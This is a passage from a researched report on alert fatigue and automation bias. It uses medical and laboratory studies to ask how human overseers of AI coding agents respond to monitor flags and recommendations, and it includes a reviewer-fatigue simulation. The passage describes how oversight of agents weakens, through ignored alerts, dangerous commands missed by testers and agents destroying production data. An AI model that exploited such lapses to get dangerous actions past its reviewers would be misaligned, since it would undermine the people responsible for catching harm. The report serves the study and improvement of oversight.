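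Clinicians may have tired of the alerts, but they also had good reason to doubt them. Légat and colleagues explain that the software often warns about a whole class of related drugs, including many that are unlikely to cause a reaction. The software also relies on poor records. In one study, 55 patients returned to a medical centre within a year of a negative penicillin skin test, and staff had again recorded 20 of them as allergic without a proper reason. Rewording an alert based on such a record would not make it more accurate.

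Clinicians seem to ignore comments from newer AI systems less often. In the 2026 trial by Agweyu and colleagues, they completely ignored 23% of AI Consult's red alerts. That figure isn't directly comparable with the older ones, because clinicians could follow part of AI Consult's advice, whereas studies of allergy alerts usually record only whether the prescriber accepted or overrode the alert.

### Too many alerts, or the same alert too often

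Ancker and colleagues tested their two explanations for alert fatigue (cognitive overload and desensitisation) on records from primary care clinics in and around New York City. A typical clinician received over 4,000 care reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year, and accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

If overload is the cause, clinicians with more work, more complicated work or more uninformative alerts should accept fewer alerts. The researchers could not judge over a million alerts by hand, so as a stand-in for uninformative alerts they used repeats, which the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Repeats made up 26% of a typical clinician's reminders and 32% of their drug alerts.

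The number of patients or visits a clinician had made no detectable difference. What mattered was the reminders themselves:

- For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder (rate ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.82).
- For each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats, they were 10% less likely to accept one (0.90, 0.86 to 0.95).

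These are relative changes, so a 30% drop would lower a 20% acceptance rate to 14%. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on an average of 0.60 per visit. If a fourth reminder lowered the acceptance rate to 14%, that average would fall to 0.56.

However, these figures compare different clinicians, so they don't show what happens when the same clinician starts to receive more reminders. A visit also has room for only so many tests and vaccinations, so a clinician might read every reminder carefully and still accept a smaller share. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which doesn't fit the overload explanation. The researchers think this may reflect some unmeasured difference between the clinicians' patients.

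Clinicians also tended to stick to their first decision. When they overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode later repeats for the same patient 88% of the time, compared with 52% when they accepted the first one. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. This could be fatigue, but a doctor who has established that a patient tolerates a drug should keep overriding the same warning. Either way, the repeat rarely changes the decision, which is why Ancker and colleagues recommend reducing repeats first.

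Their test of desensitisation was much smaller. They followed six new reminders, each for at least six months, to see whether clinicians accepted them less often as the novelty wore off. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one reminder, which was for flu vaccination in patients over 65. Late in the season, many of those patients would already have had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly and then declined, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

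Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. These clinicians were also receiving thousands of alerts a year, so they may have become less responsive to alerts in general before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

In 2016, a hospital in Seoul changed the form of its alerts by introducing prescribing software without pop-ups. Warnings appeared under the prescription as the doctor typed, and the doctor could ignore them without clicking anything. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) analysed 2.7 million of these alerts to 993 doctors over 18 months. Doctors overrode 61.9% of them, which is fairly low compared with earlier studies.

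But overrides became more common after about a year. The rate averaged 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve, and it rose most among doctors who received the most alerts. The gentler form therefore did not prevent overrides from rising, and the study cannot show how much it helped, because there was no comparison group with pop-ups. The researchers also report that the software issued alerts more often after the first year, so it is hard to separate the effect of time from the effect of volume.

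### Fewer alarms, more of them false

Laboratory experiments can better separate the effect of false alarms from the effect of alarm volume. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered supplies, which required mental arithmetic, while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. When an alarm went off, they had to decide whether to send the container back for reworking, but they could not check whether the alarm was right.

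Every group had an equally accurate alarm system, which caught 80% of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. Only the number of bad containers differed between groups, so the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 10% to 90%. Participants practised and were then told exactly how reliable their alarms were. By the second half of the experiment, participants whose alarms were right 10% of the time responded to only about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time responded to almost all of theirs.

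The system's error rates imply that the 10% group heard about 42 alarms per 100 containers and the 90% group about 73, so the people who ignored the most alarms had heard the fewest. This is good evidence that false alarms can make people unresponsive without a high volume of alarms. But each half of the experiment lasted only about 13 minutes, so it doesn't show that a high volume is harmless.

Participants whose alarms were usually false did best by ignoring them all, because a correct decision gained two points and a wrong one lost two. In the three groups whose alarms were right at most half the time, 16 of 35 participants ignored at least 90% of them, another 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all. The stakes are different for an overseer of an AI agent, since losing a production database usually does far more harm than refusing a harmless command.

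In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let participants check alarms against other data, and participants were far less likely to ignore the alarms. This held in a third experiment where checking was more laborious, but in a fourth, the workload from other tasks affected the result. So the content of a message can matter even when the false-alarm rate stays the same. This favours including a reason with each flag, provided the overseer has time to check it.

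### What people learn from alerts and from silence

People may respond differently to a monitor's false alarms than to its misses. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler call acting on an alert "compliance" and not acting when there is no alert "reliance". Meyer had earlier suggested that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. After many false alarms, people would respond slowly to the next alert, or not at all. After many misses, they would stop trusting that no alert means no problem and watch the situation themselves, leaving less attention for other work.

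*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students, eight in each of four groups. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, a failure that occurred in half of the 80 trials. Three groups had an aid that gave a spoken alert when it detected a failure. The table shows what each aid did and how quickly students responded to failures it correctly announced.

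| Aid | True alerts | False alarms | Misses | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 seconds |

As Meyer predicted, participants with the miss-prone aid responded to its alerts as quickly as those with a perfect aid, but watched the gauge more closely between alerts. They caught 95% of the failures the aid missed, but the extra watching made them worse at the joystick task than people with a perfect aid.

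False alarms did more damage. Participants whose aid gave false alarms were slower to respond to true alerts than people with no aid, probably because they checked the gauge before acting. They were also less accurate at detecting failures than the unaided group. Even when there was no alert, they did worse at the joystick task than people with a perfect aid. This aid never missed a failure, but its false alarms had apparently weakened participants' trust in its silence too.

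Dixon and colleagues suggest that a false alarm is easier to notice than a miss and may make people distrust the whole system. They also acknowledge that the group that received false alarms heard 72 alerts, compared with 40 for the group with the perfect aid, so the interruptions themselves could explain the result. An earlier experiment by Dixon and Wickens, in which pilots flew simulated drones, had similar results, but its measure of performance on the pilots' other tasks was too imprecise to be conclusive.

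After each trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the participant had been right, so participants could learn about the aid's misses right away. A developer can often see within a minute that an alert was false, but may take months to discover that the monitor missed something, or may never find out. So overseers will probably learn to distrust an alert much faster than they learn to distrust the absence of one.

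### Complacency when silence is usually right

People who rarely find a danger the monitor missed have little reason to keep checking. In the example from the first section, only about one in 9,500 of the actions that passed without an alert was dangerous. At 30 seconds per action, a developer would have to read for about 79 hours, on average, to find one. This may be worthwhile if the danger is the loss of a hospital's records, but not if it is the loss of a test file, so people who check less are not always being complacent.

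Complacency is easier to study in tasks where a person has to keep looking whether or not the machine helps. In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through a patient's bowel to look for polyps, and removes those that might turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that flags suspected polyps on the screen without giving a reason or recommending treatment. Supporters of flags might hope that this keeps the doctor's own judgement active.

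*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares how doctors at four centres in Poland performed in colonoscopies without AI during the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it in late 2021. After the introduction, the centres switched the AI on or off according to the date. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

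The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) before AI was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

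When the doctors did have AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 colonoscopies. That is higher than the 22.4% they achieved without it in the same period, but lower than the 28.4% they had achieved before the AI arrived. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues point out that trials comparing colonoscopies with and without AI may overstate its benefit if the same doctors perform both and get worse at working without it.

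The researchers suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they had to work without the AI. They cite one experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI marked the polyps, and another in which people reading mammograms missed more cancers when they expected AI support. If the same thing happened in Poland, people can come to depend on flags even when the flags don't recommend an action, because the AI takes over part of the search.

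### How far to trust the colonoscopy result

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes around the time the centres introduced it may have affected the results. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI to 1,382 afterwards, over periods of about the same length. Busier doctors may have examined each patient faster, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this omission important because inspection time could have considerably affected detection.

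The patients differed too, and adjustment may not have removed every difference. Some of the fall may also be a return to normal after an unusually good period, since rates fell furthest at the two centres where they were highest to begin with. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was about 0.06 per colonoscopy in both periods.

A later trial found no lasting decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7% of colonoscopies before using AI and 30.0% after they stopped using it. Neither the six experienced doctors nor the seven less experienced ones showed a significant change.

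Pedersen and colleagues offer an explanation that would fit both studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so dependence might fade once people know they have to manage alone. Or the Polish doctors may have mainly missed small growths, which the Norwegian trial did not count. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

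A third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), followed doctors for longer, covering 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at one Japanese centre that installed AI in half its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, points out that doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. It suggests that the AI's marks may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The study matched similar patients but did not randomise them, so the groups may still have differed.

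Together, the three studies make a permanent loss of skill look less likely than the Polish result did alone. They don't rule out a temporary loss of attention among people who use a monitor only on some days. A developer who works with a monitored agent on one project and an unmonitored one on another would be in a similar position.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

If attention runs out with use, a monitor that asks for too many reviews could let more dangers through than one that asks for fewer. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan simulated this for a person reviewing the actions of a coding agent. A guard, which is a monitor that scores each action for risk, allows low-scoring actions and escalates the rest. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on the number of reviews so far:

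reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews − capacity)).

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every danger in the first 25 reviews. Each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points. After 50 reviews, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5, so the reviewer misses half the dangers. At 65 reviews, it reaches the minimum of 0.2 and stays there.

Turan applied the formula to 125 agent actions, of which 83 were dangerous enough to need a human's approval or a block. The guard does best when it escalates only some of the actions. If it escalates all of them, the reviewer performs at the minimum level for nearly half the session, and if it escalates too few, it lets dangerous actions through itself.

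| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangers let through at the best share | Dangers let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This is a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve and no real reviewers. Full escalation comes out worse because the simulation assumes that reliability falls with every review beyond capacity, so the result is not evidence that people tire in this way. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study that measures the curve.

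The assumption about fresh reviewers looks far too generous. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, and their catch rate was lower after 50 prompts. The formula also has no term for rest, so taking a break would not restore the reviewer's attention. Two-thirds of the actions in Turan's set were dangerous because it deliberately included many hard cases. If only 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, escalating 64% of all actions would overwhelm the reviewer with safe ones.

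The formula also counts only the number of reviews, so it assumes that volume tires reviewers and that false alarms have no extra effect, which is disputed. Stopping a real danger tires the simulated reviewer exactly as much as dismissing a false alarm. The experiment by Manzey and colleagues suggests that real people respond very differently to the two. A more realistic curve would let reliability depend on how many recent alerts had been true, and perhaps on whether the reviewer could check them.

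### An experiment that could separate the causes

None of the studies described here independently varied the form and number of warnings over several weeks. The hotline experiment by Adam and colleagues compared flags with recommendations, but over only eight decisions. Ancker and colleagues had years of data on the number of alerts, but did not compare different forms of the same alert.

A suitable experiment could randomly assign developers to receive either flags or recommendations, and either 10 or 50 of them a day, for at least two months. Cha and colleagues' results suggest a full year would be better. The researchers would also have to control the share of true alerts. If they raised the number of alerts by making the monitor more sensitive, most of the additional ones would be false, so volume and accuracy would change together. To keep 20% of alerts true, they would need two real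 or planted dangers a day in the low-volume groups and ten in the high-volume groups. Other groups could receive the same number of alerts with a different share of true ones.

The monitor should also miss some of the planted dangers, so that the researchers could see who still checked when it gave no warning. Switching it off for the final week would show how well the developers worked without it.

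## Whether overseers can tell a right warning from a wrong one

An overseer who reads every warning still has to decide which ones to believe. The overseer can reject a right warning or accept a wrong one, and researchers have mostly studied these two mistakes separately. In studies of prescribing software, researchers look for right warnings among those that clinicians rejected. In experiments on AI advice, they plant errors and count how many people accept them.

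### Checking overrides against the chart

Across the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts. Reviewers who checked the overrides against patients' charts and clinical guidelines judged 29% to 100% of them appropriate. Reviewers within a study usually agreed with each other, with kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) ranging from 0.79 to 0.97. But results varied widely between studies, even for a single type of alert.

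| Type of alert | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0–95% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 27–88% |
| Drugs that are risky for older patients | 14–57% |

Differences in clinicians' judgement are unlikely to explain a range of 0% to 95%. Hospitals use different alert rules, and some researchers reviewed only a small sample of overrides. The quality of the alerts also matters, because overriding a wrong alert counts as appropriate even if the clinician did it carelessly.

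The measure also leaves out the alerts that clinicians accepted, so one type of alert can score better than another even when clinicians wrongly override a larger share of it. In one of the studies, set in intensive care, clinicians overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts but only 2.3% of alerts about older patients. Reviewers judged 87.5% of the kidney overrides appropriate, compared with 14.3% of the overrides for older patients. If the reviewed overrides were typical, clinicians wrongly overrode about 12% of all kidney alerts and 2% of all alerts about older patients.

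The systematic review suggests that hospitals could start reducing alert fatigue with drug-allergy and duplicate-drug alerts, because most overrides of these were appropriate, but that may not suit every hospital. At two hospitals in Riyadh, overrides of allergy alerts were among the least often appropriate (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*). Pharmacists judged 23 of 37 overrides appropriate for one kind of allergy alert and 16 of 37 for another. The samples are small, but they suggest that a hospital should audit its own overrides before turning off a type of alert.

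### Injuries after bad overrides

Reviewers in the intensive care study also found 16.5 possible or definite drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The odds of injury were about six times as high after an inappropriate override (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.7), and patients stayed in intensive care about two days longer.

The gap varied by type of alert. For kidney alerts, the rates were 30.8 per 100 after inappropriate overrides and 0 after appropriate ones. For dose alerts, they were 17.6 and 11.1. A separate study of dose alerts found lower rates of 5.0 and 1.3.

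These results suggest that the reviewers' criteria identified real dangers. But the results don't show how many injuries clinicians would have prevented by following the alerts, because doctors may be more willing to override a sound warning when a patient is very ill and has few alternatives. Some patients also came to harm after appropriate overrides, so an organisation that judged its overseers only by outcomes would sometimes blame people who had decided well.

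### What people write when they have to give a reason

Requiring a reason for each override was the strongest predictor of success in Roshanov and colleagues' analysis of decision support trials. But the reasons clinicians give suggest that many reject warnings without thinking again, which supporters hope the requirement will prevent.

Physicians at the two Riyadh hospitals overrode 4.2 million alerts in two and a half years, and had to pick a reason from a menu each time. They chose "Physician Approved Override", which only restates the decision, 43% of the time and "No Overridden Reason Selected" another 38%. They typed an explanation for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC". Yet pharmacists judged 79% of a sample of 307 overrides appropriate, so a useless reason is weak evidence that the override was wrong.

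A sensible reason for overriding a warning is also weak evidence that the override was a good one. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined drug-interaction alerts at primary care practices in the Boston area, which had already removed many false alarms from their software. They reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68% appropriate. The most common reason was "Will monitor as recommended", but among the appropriate overrides with that reason, charts showed the monitoring in only 43 of 121 cases (36%). Clinicians who said they would adjust the dose followed through more often, in 21 of 35 cases.

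If an override counts as good only when the clinician also did what it required, the share of good overrides falls from 68% to 43%. Staff physicians, the more experienced group, followed through on 47% of their appropriate overrides, compared with 75% for other clinicians. Clinicians chose "Other" without explaining it 80 times, but Slight and colleagues found a possible justification in the patient's notes in 70 of those cases.

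A monitor for AI agents could itself check whether some promises are kept. For example, if a developer approves a deletion with the note "will back up first", the monitor can hold the command until a backup exists.

Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan made overrides much more laborious. A physician who wanted to combine two drugs against the manufacturer's warning had to get a password from a pharmacist and then select a reason. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, counted 170 alerts in a year after merging repeats. Physicians still overrode 65% of them, and nearly always selected "others" as the reason. The researchers found no record of harm from the 111 overrides, so the physicians may have been right, but so small a sample could easily miss rare injuries.

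A randomised trial is better evidence of whether the requirement changes decisions. *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians Avoid Unsafe Opioid Prescribing* (Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues, 2022) covered 48 practices and 22,616 patients with new pain, such as back pain or headache, for which opioids are rarely appropriate. Every clinician who ordered an opioid saw a guideline. At half the practices, the software also asked for a written justification that would appear in the patient's record. The odds of an opioid prescription were 26% lower at those practices, but the confidence interval ran from 54% lower to 18% higher, so it is unclear from this trial whether the requirement helped.

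The requirement may have been too weak. In an earlier pilot trial on antibiotics, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2016), if a clinician left the box empty, the sentence "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given" appeared in the record, where colleagues could read it. The health systems in the opioid trial asked the researchers to leave out such a statement. *Clinicians' Reasons for Non-Visit-Based, No-Infectious-Diagnosis-Documented Antibiotic Prescribing* (2025) reports that requiring a diagnosis or rationale does reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing. The prospect of colleagues reading their reason may influence clinicians more than having to type it.

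Kraemer and colleagues also tested monthly emails comparing clinicians' prescribing with their peers'. The odds of an opioid prescription were 40% lower at practices assigned to receive the emails, a statistically significant difference. But the estimated difference was just as large in the months before the first email, so the emails probably don't explain it.

### Radiologists with a wrong suggestion

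A well-known experiment on wrong suggestions predates the use of language models for medical advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the radiologists saw ratings that they thought came from a new AI product; the first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

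| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still misread more than half of these mammograms. The researchers made up the AI and chose its error rate, so the figures show how people react when a source they trust starts making mistakes, but not how often this happens in clinics.

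### Physicians with a faulty language model

Language models can support a wrong answer with a fluent argument. A 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

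Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include the three cases on which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice would have scored about 62% on the other three. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether bad advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which bad advice was worse than no advice.

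How a model presents its advice can also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either unaided or with advice from GPT-4. The advice took one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. It included GPT-4's mistakes. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's, or the first one on its list. The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

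| Form of advice | Matched when GPT-4 was right | Matched when GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Diagnosis with reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped them spot errors. This fits the comparison with the ranked list, but radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with little explanation rejected wrong advice about as often as those who saw the reasoning. GPT-4 was also right more often when it gave its reasoning (80% of cases, against 75% for the single diagnosis). When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three forms of advice or wrong in all three, the reasoning made no significant difference.

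The ranked-list result casts some doubt on the FDA's view that a list of options leaves more of the decision to the professional than a directive does. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that physicians may see a list of five as complete and stop thinking of other possibilities.

People can also agree with wrong advice because they would have made the same mistake alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured this by running an AI assistant even when the doctor could not see its suggestions. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% if they couldn't. So about 70% of the agreement might have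 happened anyway, and the remaining difference could be chance (odds ratio 2.08, 0.89 to 5.19). Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the correct one from 62.3% to 74.6%. Someone from the company that makes the assistant co-wrote the study.

### Right answers abandoned

The main argument for critique is that people who decide first can compare wrong advice with their own answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how well this protects them in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. After answering each question, they saw an AI system's answer with passages from its sources, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own.

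Participants' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 64.3% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time, so they gave up a right answer in about a third of those cases.

Whether physicians kept their right answers seemed to depend on the passages the AI cited. They kept 92% when they thought no passage supported the AI's wrong answer, but only 35% when they thought at least one did. These percentages come from just 48 decisions. The researchers also didn't vary the passages at random, and physicians judged them after seeing the AI's answer, so a persuasive answer may have made the passages seem more supportive.

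Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without showing that the answer is correct. A monitor's flag can have the same weakness. If it says that a volume serves production and cites a configuration file, the developer may see the volume's name there, feel reassured, and not notice that the file is a year old. Supporters of flags want monitors to give reasons that people can check, but people may accept a flag simply because it comes with a reason.

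Expertise does not consistently protect overseers from wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, as the mammography experiment would suggest. Spitzer and colleagues, however, found broadly similar effects among radiologists with more and less experience. Experts may also gain less from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), a language model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. A monitor may therefore improve new employees' decisions the most when it is right and harm them the most when it is wrong.

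### When a recommendation is worth its errors

Suppose recommendations lead to better decisions than flags when the monitor is right, and to worse decisions when it is wrong. Which form is better overall then depends on how often the monitor is right. Let *q* be the share of its messages that are right, which for a monitor that speaks only when it sees a problem is its positive predictive value. Let *aR* be the chance that the overseer decides correctly after a right recommendation and *bR* the chance after a wrong one. For flags, the chances are *aF* and *bF*. The overall chance of a correct decision is

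- with recommendations: *q* × *aR* + (1 − *q*) × *bR*
- with flags: *q* × *aF* + (1 − *q*) × *bF*

Recommendations do better when

*q*(*aR* − *aF*) > (1 − *q*)(*bF* − *bR*).

The left side is what they gain when the monitor is right, and the right side is what they lose when it is wrong. Solving for *q* gives the break-even condition:

*q* > (*bF* − *bR*) / ((*aR* − *aF*) + (*bF* − *bR*)).

In an invented example, overseers who receive a right message decide correctly 92% of the time if it is a recommendation and 80% if it is a flag. After a wrong message, they decide correctly 40% of the time with a recommendation and 65% with a flag. Recommendations therefore lead to more correct decisions overall only if the monitor is right more than about 68% of the time, or 0.25 / (0.12 + 0.25). If it is right 90% of the time, overseers decide correctly in 86.8% of cases with recommendations and 78.5%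 with flags. If it is right half the time, they decide correctly in 66% of cases with recommendations and 72.5% with flags.

This treats both mistakes as equally bad. If rejecting a right warning instead costs *K* times as much as obeying a wrong one, the gain from recommendations counts *K* times as much:

*q* > (*bF* − *bR*) / (*K*(*aR* − *aF*) + (*bF* − *bR*)).

| Cost of rejecting a right warning, relative to obeying a wrong one | Share of messages that must be right for recommendations to win |
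|---|---|
| One-tenth | 95% |
| Equal | 68% |
| 10 times | 17% |
| 100 times | 2% |

The top row might describe a hospital where a false warning could make a doctor withhold an urgent treatment and a missed one would lead only to mild side effects. The monitor in the first section, whose alerts were right just under 1.8% of the time, is near the bottom row. With these values, it should recommend refusal only if losing the data would be at least 116 times as bad as stalling the agent, which is quite possible for a production database.

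However, the four chances would change for such a monitor. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people whose alarms were right 10% of the time ignored most of them, so an overseer who gets 56 alerts for each true one is unlikely to follow 92% of the right recommendations. A company would have to measure all four chances at its monitor's real accuracy by comparing both forms when right and when wrong, as Sarter and Schroeder did with icing displays.

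In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists followed GPT-4's ranked list of diagnoses less often than its single diagnosis when the model was right, and more often when it was wrong. If those rates held, the list would be the worse choice at any level of model accuracy, although the researchers suggest that it may suit a more accurate model.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. This applies particularly to systems that give people information or recommendations for decisions, so it covers descriptions as well as advice. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary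 competence, training and authority.

These duties don't apply yet because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside both groups.

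The Act requires that overseers can be aware of automation bias, but sets no standard for how often they must catch a wrong output. Awareness may not be enough to prevent mistakes. All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and errors in the advice still lowered their scores. Because everyone had the training, the trial can't show whether the errors would have lowered scores more without it. To find out, researchers would have to assign the training at random and give both groups the same mix of sound and faulty advice. If all the advice were faulty, training that made people reject everything would look like a complete success.

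## Whether a warning improves the outcome

An overseer can believe a correct warning and act on it without improving the outcome. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, AI Consult improved clinicians' records without clearly improving patients' recovery. *A Trial of a “Kidney Action Team” for Hospitalized Patients* (Rethinking Clinical Trials, 2025) summarises four reasons an alert may fail, given by F. Perry Wilson, a Yale kidney specialist who has led several trials of hospital alerts. The clinician may already know about the problem, not care about it, have no specific action to take, or take an action that makes no difference to the patient. Better wording might help with the second and third, but not when the treatment itself is ineffective.

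Wilson's trials concern acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that affects about 15% of hospital patients. It causes no obvious symptoms, so doctors usually detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. Clinicians record it in fewer than half of cases and often skip basic tests, so an alert seemed likely to help.

### A pop-up that changed little

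*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a pop-up on 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. Software randomly assigned each patient to the alert or to usual care. In the alert group, the pop-up appeared whenever someone authorized to order treatment opened the patient's record. It linked to an order set, a menu of blood tests, urine tests and kidney scans. It didn't show which tests the patient needed or which of their drugs might be harming the kidneys, so it was close to a flag with a list of options attached.

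Clinicians noticed the kidney injury alert and listed the condition among the patient's problems more often (70.0% of cases with the alert and 63.0% without). They also ordered slightly more urine tests and intravenous fluids. But within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in usual care had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury. The relative risk was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13), so the alert is unlikely to have reduced these outcomes by more than about 7%. The researchers had decided beforehand that a 20% reduction would justify interrupting clinicians.

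### More deaths at two hospitals

Results differed between hospitals. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients with the alert died within 14 days (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 in usual care (8.6%). Two years before the trial, the death rate at these hospitals was also 8.6%, which suggests that the alert group's rate was the unusual one. Adjusting for differences between the patients lowered the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58 (1.08 to 2.31).

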